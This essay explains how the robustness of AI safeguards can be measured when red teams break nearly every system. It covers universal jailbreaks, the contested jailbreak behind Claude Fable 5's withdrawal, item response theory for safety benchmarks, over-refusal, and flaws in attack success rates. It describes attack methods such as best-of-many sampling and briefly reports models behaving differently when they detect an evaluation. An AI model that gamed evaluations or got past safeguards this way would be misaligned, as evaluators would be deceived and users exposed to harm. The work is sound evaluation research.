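# Measuring the robustness of AI safeguards when every system can be jailbroken

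## What a red-team verdict says when every system fails

AI safeguards are measures that stop an AI system from giving harmful help, such as with building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The developer trains the model itself to refuse such requests. The provider can add classifiers, which are smaller AI models that check users' requests and the model's answers and block those that look dangerous. Its monitoring teams can study patterns of use, and it can ban accounts. A system is a model together with the safeguards its provider runs around it, so the same model can be part of one system that is well defended and another that is barely defended.

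A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a system to give help its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks work for only one request or a few, but a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. Usage varies, though. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, uses the term for an added text that works across many requests, possibly in unrelated domains. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines it as a prompt that unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours. Each study sets its own threshold, so two claims about universal jailbreaks may describe different things.

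Developers and governments test safeguards by having red teams, made up of people or programs, attack them. A red team's verdict is usually just whether it broke the system. Expert teams have broken nearly every leading system they have reported testing, so the word "jailbroken" now applies to well-protected and poorly protected systems alike.

### From threat model to verdict

A red-team exercise starts from a threat model, which states who the attackers are, what they want, and what access and resources they have. A lone novice with an ordinary account poses a different problem from a group of specialists with weeks to work. Access alone can decide the outcome. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that has tested AI systems since 2023. In the exercises behind its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its experts very quickly broke open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone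 can download. Users can cheaply undo such a system's refusal training and switch off any filter outside the model.

The testers next assemble harmful requests that the system should refuse, and decide how long they will have and which version of the safeguards they will attack. They first make the requests without a jailbreak to see which ones the system refuses. This check matters because UK AISI found that some malicious requests got a direct answer without one. The team then tries existing jailbreak techniques, adapts those that almost work and, if necessary, invents new ones.

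A person or a program decides whether each response counts as a successful attack. Compliance is easy to check, but a system may agree to help and then give wrong or useless instructions. UK AISI cautions that compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. To count an attack as a strong universal jailbreak, the institute also requires the answers to be nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

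A rule then turns these judgements into a verdict. Write s(a) for the share of the harmful requests on which attack a succeeds. The team picks a threshold t and declares the system broken if

max s(a) ≥ t,

where the maximum runs over every attack that the team tried. With 50 requests and a threshold of 80%, a jailbreak that works on 40 of them breaks the system and one that works on 39 does not. The verdict keeps only whether the best attack cleared the threshold. It discards the failures that came before, the days of work and the cost. It also depends on the attackers' patience, since trying more attacks can raise the maximum but never lower it. A team that stops on Tuesday may pass a system that it would have failed on Friday.

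### The evidence that every system fails

The broadest evidence comes from UK AISI, which has studied more than 30 leading systems and reports universal jailbreaks for every system whose safeguards it tested. The finding covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025. In an announcement, the UK government made the much weaker claim that every system "remains vulnerable to some form of bypass", which would be true if each system had just one narrow flaw.

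Results from 2026 are mostly consistent. According to CNAS, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April. In June, its testers worked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, said in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that they had found a jailbreak for single questions and answers within a few hours of getting access, and had extended it to some multi-step tasks in two more days. The institute called this "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, but did not claim to have found one. According to SC Media, the testers did not get the system to complete long malicious tasks from start to finish. UK AISI's red-team posts from July to November 2026 cover other subjects, such as the monitors inside AI companies and cheating in evaluations, and none is a new survey of jailbreaks.

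Researchers outside government report similar results. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, to help with cyberattacks. They also cite research by one of them that combined simple public techniques and found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks to break 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

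Some exceptions limit what "every system fails" can mean. CNAS cites a defence that Anthropic tested in January 2026. Attackers found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one in more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. In July, FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests safeguards, compared four systems under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average cost of less than $300 each, but none for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

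A clean result of this kind holds only for the effort spent on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol withstood FAR.AI's test, but a universal jailbreak from elsewhere got through its safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that narrow jailbreaks work against every safeguard in the industry and that people will probably find universal ones in time. The defensible version of "every system fails" is that narrow flaws turn up everywhere, that universal jailbreaks have turned up in most leading systems, and that a few of the best-defended systems have so far withstood particular red teams.

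### Finding a flaw and ranking systems

When red teaming is used to look for flaws, one working jailbreak is enough to refute the claim that a system has no jailbreak of that kind. It also gives the developer something to fix. Both points hold even if rival systems fail too. UK AISI treats finding and fixing vulnerabilities with developers as a key part of its work, and it lists the quick repair of universal jailbreaks among the reasons some safeguards have improved.

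Comparing systems takes more than an example of each one failing. A company choosing between two suppliers has to know which system is harder to misuse, and a developer has to know whether this year's safeguards improve on last year's. If a red team breaks all ten systems it tests, its verdicts don't rank any of them above another. The question "can experts break it?" has lost what test theory calls discrimination, the power to separate stronger from weaker test-takers. Counting reported flaws does not help much, since a system with a long list may simply have attracted more testers.

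Systems that all fail a red-team test can still differ greatly in how hard they are to jailbreak. UK AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while others took specialists many hours to break. It found a roughly 40-fold difference in the expert time needed for two systems released six months apart. Robustness also varies within a system. Safeguards against biological misuse are often much stronger than those for other kinds of request, partly because some filters cover only one category. A single verdict on the whole system therefore combines safeguards that an attacker would treat separately.

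The data suggest that general ability, though easier to measure, is a poor proxy for robustness. UK AISI compared models' scores on a standard science benchmark with the success rate of attacks from a public competition and found almost no relation (R² = 0.097, meaning that ability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness). The institute attributes strong safeguards mainly to the effort that developers put into building and testing them.

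A graded measure can separate systems that a pass-or-fail verdict treats as the same. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. Both would fail a test that allowed no breaks, even though Astra did much better. That ranking is uncertain, because OpenAI chose the tests and because performance against a given set of attacks is weak evidence about untried ones.

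### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute involving one reported jailbreak took a widely used system offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which it says share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic says that its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch and found no universal jailbreak.

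On 12 June the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter that imposed export controls on both systems. The company then needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees in the United States, according to a law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both off for everyone.

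The official reason, Lutnick wrote, was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain which military uses he had in mind, according to the Harvard Law Review's essay on the published letter, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

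Lutnick's stated ground was diversion, and the jailbreak explanation comes from other sources. On the day of the order, Anthropic said it understood that the government believed it had learned of a way round Fable 5's safeguards. By 30 June, Anthropic was saying that the directive followed a report in which Amazon researchers had bypassed them. Unnamed officials gave a similar account in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and pointed to the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the shutdown to "an alleged narrow cyber jailbreak", and "alleged" seems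 the right word. The diversion and jailbreak explanations are compatible, since a working jailbreak would make a public system more useful to a foreign intelligence service.

The parties disagreed most about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic at first said the demonstration had found a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model the company tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The officials who spoke to Fox Business instead said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced Mythos 5. They also accused Anthropic of dismissing their concerns. A source close to the company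 denied this and said that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

The two accounts of the severity cannot both be right if they concern the same finding. Anthropic named the models it used for comparison, but its own product was at stake. The officials spoke anonymously and gave no test results. When CNAS reviewed the episode on 26 June, it still described the severity as contested.

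Anthropic also objected in principle, arguing that if a narrow potential jailbreak were reason enough to recall a system, the same standard would halt new releases by every leading developer. This is hard to dispute, given the evidence that narrow flaws turn up everywhere. A defender of the order could answer that a jailbreak matters more when the underlying model is more dangerous, and Kessler did speak of the risks of disseminating this particular model. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the decision depend on what an attacker gains and how easily, which the existence of a jailbreak alone does not establish.

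Access came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but the exemption did not cover Fable 5, as Mayer Brown notes. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both systems, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned the next day.

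In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, though Anthropic is the only source for this judgement. Red teaming is meant to lead to repairs like this one. However, the 99% figure covers only one technique and doesn't show how long a new attacker would need to find another.

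### Candidate measures

The episode prompted proposals for grading jailbreaks by severity. Anthropic suggests scoring how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of task it unlocks, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. CNAS proposes similar criteria and adds depth, meaning whether the jailbreak keeps working through long tasks or only for a single exchange. These scales grade known jailbreaks, so ranking systems also requires measuring how often attacks succeed or the resources an attacker needs to succeed.

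The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds, under a stated rule for counting success. Success over repeated attempts is the share of requests on which at least one of a fixed number of tries succeeds, so it reflects the attacker's persistence. Expert hours are the time skilled people take to find a jailbreak of a stated strength. For automated attacks, the equivalent measure is the computing power used to reach a given level of success. The price of a working jailbreak combines labour, computing and access fees in a single sum.

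## Why a test that everyone fails carries no information

Test theory grew out of school examinations and psychological questionnaires, whose designers need to know which questions help tell candidates apart. It also applies to red teaming if we treat the AI system as the test-taker and each scored challenge as an item, which the system passes when its safeguards hold. An item is hard when few systems pass it. "Withstand expert attack, however long it lasts" is a single, very hard item.

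### Difficulty, variance and discrimination

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus an error. The true score is the average a test-taker would get over endless repetitions of the test. Nobody can observe the true score, so the theory is based on differences between test-takers. A test is reliable to the extent that differences in observed scores come from differences in true scores.

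An item's difficulty is its pass rate p, the share of test-takers who pass it. This definition is standard but confusing, because a high value means an easy item. If a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, the variance of the results is p(1−p). The variance is highest, at 0.25, when half the test-takers pass, and it is zero when all pass or all fail.

An item's variance, p(1−p), is proportional to the number of pairs of systems it ranks. Among N systems, Np pass and N(1−p) fail, so the item ranks N²p(1−p) pairs, each with one system that passes and one that fails. Ten systems form 45 pairs. An item that five of them pass ranks 25 of those pairs, an item that only one passes ranks nine, and an item that all ten fail ranks none.

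An item's discrimination is the correlation between results on that item and total scores on the other items. If an item discriminates well, the systems that pass it also tend to do well on the rest of the test. The formula for correlation divides by the spread of both quantities. When every system fails an item, the results on that item have no spread, so its discrimination is zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

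The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies these statistics to 66 language models and 567 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. One question correlated at 0.84 with the rest of the exam. Others had correlations near zero or below it, so some models that did well overall did worse on them. A negative correlation may mean that the answer key is wrong or the wording is ambiguous. In a jailbreak test, it could also arise because a weak model agrees to a harmful request but answers so poorly that the judge does not count the answer as harmful. The weak model would then pass an item that a more capable and better-defended model fails.

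### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when scores bunch at the bottom of a scale, and a ceiling effect when they bunch at the top. The same red-team results can show either, depending on whether the attackers or the defenders are being scored. If the attackers always succeed, their scores are at the ceiling and every defender's score is at the floor.

A test item with no time limit would give zero to both of the UK AISI systems whose breaking times differed 40-fold, so the scores would not show the difference. Equal scores of zero are therefore not evidence that the systems are equally weak.

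AI researchers know this problem mainly from the other end of the scale, as saturation. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best score yet achieved. If the top models bunch together anywhere on the scale, the benchmark has stagnated. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses "saturation" more broadly, for any loss of a benchmark's ability to tell systems apart, which often but not always happens near a ceiling.

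Akhtar and colleagues also built an index of saturation, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the scores converge, so a test on which the top five systems all score zero would get the maximum. Of 60 text benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

That count depends heavily on how the index estimates the standard error. It uses the square root of the number of items, instead of the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. For a 400-item benchmark with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 90%, the index is about 0.70 with the square root and 0.0007 with the actual number. When the researchers switched to the actual number, the order of the benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of them stayed in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks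 by saturation is therefore much more reliable than the claim that about half are saturated.

Stagnation can end if a new kind of model outperforms the rest. The unlimited-attack item could likewise become informative again if a developer built a system that no expert could ever break, because it would separate that system from all the others. The item also keeps some use as an absolute standard, since a regulator who insisted on it would learn that no current system qualifies.

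Adding items helps only if they differ in difficulty. Akhtar and colleagues found that larger benchmarks tend to be less saturated, but adding a hundred items that every system fails would not help tell the systems apart. Testers also don't always notice when a test has stopped working. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports that RealToxicityPrompts, a test of toxic output, could no longer separate several versions of GPT by 2023 but remained in wide use beyond 2024.

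### Where an item is informative

The pass rate has a weakness, which is that it depends on who took the test. An item that 90% of this year's systems pass might have stopped nearly all of those from three years ago. Item response theory, the newer approach, deals with this by estimating the test-takers and the items separately and placing both on one scale. In its two-parameter logistic model, the probability that a system passes an item is

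P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here θ is the system's robustness and b is the item's difficulty. A system whose robustness equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with θ around that point. Unlike the pass rate, b goes up as the item gets harder.

The model also gives the amount that one result adds to an estimate of θ. This quantity, the Fisher information, is

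I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The product from classical theory appears here too, but P is the chance that one particular system passes, whereas p was the share of a whole group that passed. Similarly, if a system is almost certain to fail, watching it fail adds almost nothing to what the tester already knew.

For an item with a = 1.5 and a system whose robustness matches the item's difficulty, P is 0.5 and the information is 2.25 × 0.25, or about 0.56. For a system three units less robust, a(θ − b) is −4.5, P is about 0.011, and the same item gives information of about 0.024, some 23 times less.

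Information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the estimated robustness is roughly one over the square root of the total. A standard error of half a unit therefore requires total information of 4, which takes eight well-matched items or 164 items that are three units too hard. An item six units too hard provides only about 0.0003, roughly 2,000 times less than a well-matched item.

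Raising the discrimination makes an item more informative near its own difficulty but less informative far from it, so it doesn't help a badly placed item. With a = 3, the information at the matching point quadruples to 2.25, but three units below that point it is only about 0.001, which is less than the flatter item provides there.

The item "withstand unlimited expert attack" has a difficulty far above the robustness of almost any system, so in the model it carries very little information, though never zero. In real data, the information can be exactly zero. If every system fails, the model can't estimate the item's difficulty, b, because a higher value always fits the results slightly better and the estimate grows without limit.

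No red team has unlimited time, but a verdict that omits the time limit is almost as uninformative as one from a test with no limit. Testing every system under the same limit restores some information. In FAR.AI's comparison, two of the four systems held, so the test distinguished four of the six possible pairs, the most that a single pass-or-fail test of four systems can.

### Replacing one impossible item with graded ones

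The fix is to replace the impossible item with several that a typical system has some chance of passing. Suppose one red team attacks five systems, A to E, and breaks them after 0.5, 4, 15, 60 and 300 hours respectively.

| Item | Systems that pass | Pass rate | Pairs separated, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withstands 1 hour | B, C, D, E | 0.8 | 4 |
| Withstands 10 hours | C, D, E | 0.6 | 6 |
| Withstands 100 hours | E | 0.2 | 4 |
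| Withstands unlimited attack | none | 0 | 0 |

Together, the three timed items put nine of the ten pairs in order. Only C and D remain tied, because both broke between 10 and 100 hours. If the team records when each system broke, it can order all ten pairs with almost no extra work. If testing stops before a system breaks, the team learns only a lower limit on its breaking time, which statisticians call a right-censored value.

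A system that lasts 100 hours has also lasted 10, so the timed items are not independent. Treating them as separate questions would make the result look more precise than it is. It is better to treat them as ordered steps on one graded item, and psychometricians have variants of the logistic model for this.

Makers of physical security products have long graded their tests this way. The standard for burglary-resistant safes from the American testing company UL (2009) has classes from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6. The letters stand for the means of attack (tools, torches, explosives), the number is a time in minutes, and the suffix X6 marks an attack on the body of the safe as well as the door. According to *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, by the manufacturer American Security Safes, two skilled testers with the maker's drawings get 15 minutes, counted only while their tools are in use, to open a TL-15 safe's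 door or cut a hole of at least six square inches. The ratings let buyers tell a TL-15 safe from a TL-30 without implying that either is impossible to open.

Testers can grade more than the time an attack takes. *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, rates attacks by the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access to it and equipment they require. AI testers could likewise set spending limits, or test whether a system withstands a novice, a skilled amateur and a specialist.

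Some evidence suggests that grading by attacker skill would work. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models attack other language models in more than 600 pairings. For each pairing, they recorded the share of 50 harmful requests on which at least one of up to 25 attempts succeeded. As a rough measure of skill, they converted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to log-odds, then subtracted the target's value from the attacker's.

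Attack success followed an S-shaped curve, like the two-parameter model, as the gap between attacker and target changed. On the median fitted line, an attacker equal to its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. An attacker two units ahead succeeds on about 94%, and one two units behind on about 1%. The curve is nearly flat at both ends, so a test would reveal little about the target if the attacker were far stronger or far weaker, and more if the two were near the same level.

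A target's exam score is a less reliable guide to its robustness than the smooth curve suggests. Four early Llama models were far harder to break than their scores predicted, and Panfilov and colleagues left them out of the fit that relates vulnerability to ability. Without them, ability explained 83% of the variation in vulnerability, whereas UK AISI found almost no relation in its comparison. The difference may come partly from the range of models. The 29 targets ran from a one-billion-parameter model to OpenAI's o3, and a wide spread in ability makes any link with ability look stronger. Exam scores look like a sound way to grade attackers by skill, but not to judge a system's robustness.

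### Item response models applied to safety benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight published benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks consist of requests that a model should refuse. The other three test whether a model answers harmless requests that look dangerous, how it handles health questions where the context matters, and whether it repeats common falsehoods. Each model answered each prompt once, and the benchmark's own judge scored the answer.

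The eight benchmarks began with 5,255 items. The researchers dropped those that had no scored answers and those on which every model got the same result, since an item without variation gives no information about how the models differ. That left 5,067. Only under 4% of the items were lost, probably because the 192 models ranged from one billion to about a trillion parameters, so at least one nearly always passed and at least one failed. A group of only leading systems would probably lose more.

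They fitted a two-parameter model to each benchmark, which gave every language model eight ability estimates. Then they looked for a smaller number of factors behind the pattern. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

There is strong evidence for more than one factor but weaker evidence for exactly three. Some of the standard criteria favoured three and others two, and the researchers treat "at least two" as the robust conclusion. The groupings are also a little odd, since Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, was grouped with the truthfulness test, and AdvBench, another such set, with the health questions. A benchmark's title is evidently a poor guide to which differences between models it measures.

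Knowing the difficulty of every item also allows a much shorter test. In adaptive testing, a program picks the item that is most informative at its current estimate of the model's ability, scores the answer, updates the estimate and picks again. On models kept out of the fitting, about ten items chosen this way were enough to estimate scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two sets of harmful requests, and on OR-Bench-Hard, the set of harmless requests that look harmful. The error was 18–34% lower than with ten random items, and the cost of testing fell by 97–99%. The short tests also ranked the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

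Much of that saving comes from repetition in the benchmarks. At 25 items the advantage over random selection narrowed to 4–21%, and by 50 items random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks. Anyone who can run 50 items may not need the theory. The difference between 10 and 50 items would matter a great deal in expert red teaming, where one item can take days, but nobody has shown that the same saving is possible there.

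Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied the same model to six benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 language models on each. They measured how unevenly discriminating power is spread among the items using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the discriminations divided by their mean. It ranged from 0.46 on SimpleSafetyTests, where most items discriminate about equally well, to 0.97 on the biology part of WMDP, where a small minority of items provide most of the discriminating power.

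A benchmark should be easier to shorten when its items' discriminations are more uneven. AIR-Bench 2024 scores 0.92 for unevenness, and six of its 5,694 items produced a ranking that correlated at 0.91 with the full one. SafetyBench is just as uneven, at 0.93, but the adaptive method reached a correlation of only 0.82 with 3,000 items, while random selection reached 0.90 with about 556. Spagliardi and colleagues call their measure of unevenness a rule of thumb, which seems fair.

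The same study found a severe ceiling effect. On Anthropic's red-team benchmark, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time. The fitted model still gave them abilities ranging from 1.19 to 6.06, on a scale where one unit is a standard deviation. Two models with raw scores of 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units, even though on 1,000 items those scores mean 43 unsafe answers versus one. The estimates at the very top rest on a handful of unsafe answers, so changing a single judgement could shift a model's estimate substantially. Item response theory makes better use of the few informative items near a ceiling or floor, but it cannot make up for a lack of them.

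The two studies also disagree about HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that ten chosen items beat ten random ones, while Spagliardi and colleagues found that random items did just as well. The studies used different models, and one judged its short tests mainly on how closely they reproduced the benchmark score, while the other looked at rankings. Which items are most informative therefore depends on the models tested and the purpose of the test. Spagliardi and colleagues caution that even an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the group of models tested.

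### Over-refusal

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' most directly relevant finding for jailbreak tests is that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Across the models they analysed, ability on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated strongly (0.89), and both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which uses harmless requests.

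Over-refusal is therefore a confounder in any comparison of safeguards. A system that refused every message would pass every jailbreak test but be useless. Less extreme cases are common, such as the extra harmless coding requests that Fable 5's new classifier flags. A high robustness score may come partly from a better ability to recognise danger and partly from a general reluctance to answer, and readers can't tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

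The trade-off is only a tendency. A correlation of −0.77 corresponds to about 59% shared variance, so strictness does not account for the other 41% of the variation in how models handle harmless requests. AdvBench and the health benchmark did not show the same trade-off. A fair comparison would hold the refusal rate on harmless requests equal across systems, or at least report that rate next to the robustness score.

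Averaging the two kinds of benchmark does not solve the problem. The average of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard is hard to estimate from a short test, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. With 25 adaptively chosen items, the short test's ranking of models correlated at 0.79 with the full ranking. When the researchers reversed the sign of OR-Bench-Hard, the correlation rose to 0.96. The reversed average is a clean measure of strictness, but it rewards refusing harmless requests. How much over-refusal is acceptable can't be decided on statistical grounds, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues accept that any combined score depends on a choice about how to weigh over-refusal against compliance with harmful requests.

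### Changing items and changing test-takers

All of these models assume that items stay the same. An exam board can reuse a question for years if it keeps the question secret, but attackers and developers are both trying to change jailbreaks. Once a developer learns of a technique, it can block it specifically, as Anthropic did after the Fable 5 report. The item's old difficulty value is then wrong, and a pass mostly shows that the developer has seen the item.

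Better attacks also make the test items harder. Panfilov and colleagues found that stronger attack methods shifted their curve and made it steeper, so that an attacker could succeed against targets further above its own level. "Withstand a skilled amateur" will be a harder item next year if amateurs have better tools by then. The adaptive attacks by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues show how large this effect can be. A timed or graded test therefore needs a date and a description of the attackers' tools, and testers would have to rerun old systems periodically to keep the scale consistent.

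"Adaptive" means different things for tests and attackers. An adaptive test picks the items whose outcome is most uncertain, because those sharpen the estimate of a system's overall ability, θ, while an adaptive attacker looks for whatever the system is worst at. Because the estimate pools results over many items, a system that resists 99 difficult techniques and falls to one trivial one would get a high θ. It would still offer poor protection, since an attacker needs only one technique that works. A security report should therefore list the easiest successful attack separately from the ability estimate.

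Item response models also assume that results on different items are independent once ability is taken into account. A universal jailbreak badly violates this assumption. If one reusable technique works on most of 50 harmful requests, those failures come largely from a single weakness. Treating them as separate evidence makes the estimate look far more precise than it is.

Red-team comparisons also cover too few systems to fit two parameters per item with any confidence. Examination boards calibrate items on thousands of people, and even 192 models, far more than red-team comparisons cover, proved barely enough. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split those models into two halves, fitted each half separately, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept their discrimination in the other. In a plain fit, the items kept only 28% of it on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. Adding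 statistical assumptions that rule out extreme values raised these figures to 68% and 76%. Red-team testers can still try to match items to the systems under test, but for now they will have to choose the difficulty levels by judgement.

The systems being tested can also change. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues queried a model again after two months, under the same name, and its results differed on 33.6% of the truthfulness items, compared with the roughly 2% expected from ordinary variation. A system may also behave differently because it recognises a test. To simulate this, the researchers told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either for all requests or only for certain ones.

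A statistic that detects improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, flagged at least 80% of the runs in which the extra caution was selective. The cut-off used would also flag 10% of ordinary models. When the caution applied to everything, the statistic flagged only 35% of runs, because such a model looks like an ordinary strict one. Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate caught most of the rest. The researchers warn that a model trained to evade these checks might succeed.

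Even a stable item with high discrimination may measure the wrong thing. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* reports on a set of 1,000 simple deduction puzzles about which animal fears which. The items fell into three clusters according to the correct answer: sheep, wolf, or mouse and cat. The results partly reflected which animals a model tended to name, though the benchmark was supposed to measure reasoning. WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that bears on weapons, is more relevant to safeguards. Spagliardi and colleagues count a correct answer as unsafe. The best items separate models very sharply, but by their knowledge, so a knowledgeable model with excellent safeguards would score worse than an ignorant one with none.

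Jailbreak tests can go wrong in the same way. An item's discrimination could look excellent only because the item separates systems by how they react to an odd writing style, or by whether the developer trained on that benchmark. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues similarly note that their ten-item tests can reproduce a benchmark's score without showing that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Showing that requires evidence from outside the test, above all about how people misuse these systems.

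## What an attack success rate estimates

An attack success rate (ASR) is the most familiar graded measure of robustness and the easiest to compute. Whether a system with an ASR of 4% is much harder to break than one with an ASR of 40% depends on how the testers measured the two rates.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares an attack success rate (ASR) to the results of a drug trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, against 40% on the standard treatment. Those figures describe the people in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so they treat the figures as estimates of survival in a wider population. Similarly, an ASR describes the requests that testers happened to send, but readers use it to estimate how often attacks would succeed with requests that nobody has sent yet.

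### The parts of the rate

The quantity behind an ASR is the probability, α, that an attack achieves its goal. To define it, Chouldechova and colleagues specify a distribution of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack and a criterion for success. The conditions include the attackers' resources and information, such as whether they could tune the attack on the system under test or had to develop it on another one. The criterion c(q, r) equals 1 if response r gives the kind of help with request q that the system should withhold, and 0 if it does not. With one attempt per request,

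α = Pr[c(q, r) = 1].

Testers can't calculate this directly. They use a list of n requests in place of the distribution and a judge, J, in place of the criterion, and compute

ASR = (1/n) Σ J(qᵢ, rᵢ).

The judge may be a person, a search for refusal phrases or another language model. Its verdicts are evidence about c, but they can be wrong.

An ASR also depends on the rule for combining attempts. It is usually a share of requests, not of attacks, so testers who attack each request several times must decide what counts as a success. Suppose that one jailbreak works on requests 1 to 6 out of ten and another works on requests 5 to 9. The better jailbreak has an ASR of 60%, but at least one of them works on 90% of the requests. Researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both measures, although the lower figure applies to an attacker who must settle on one reusable jailbreak and the higher one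 to an attacker who can try both.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing ASRs. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR accurately estimate its α. A larger sample helps with neither condition, because it only reduces random error.

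### The best of 392 responses against one

Their main example comes from a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues tested their own attack and an established one on Llama 2 13B, an open-weight chat model. Huang's attack had an ASR of 0.89 and the established one had 0.31, and the researchers concluded that theirs was more effective.

For each request, the new method collected 392 responses, eight under each of 49 settings of the model's sampling options. A scoring model picked the response that looked most harmful, and the judge assessed that one. The rival spent 500 steps refining its attack on each request but then got only one response. In effect, the new method's 0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 responses is harmful, while the rival's 0.31 estimates how often a single response is.

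If each response has only a 1% chance of being harmful and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 0.98. An attack that nearly always fails can therefore outscore one that works a third of the time. This doesn't show that the rival attack is better. A fairer test would have included 392 of the 500 versions that the rival attack produced along the way.

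Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two Llama 2 models with 100 requests, this time taking 49 responses under every setting. The single-response ASR stayed near 0.2 except at the most random settings. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose as the output became more random. Most of the new method's apparent advantage came from combining varied output with many tries.

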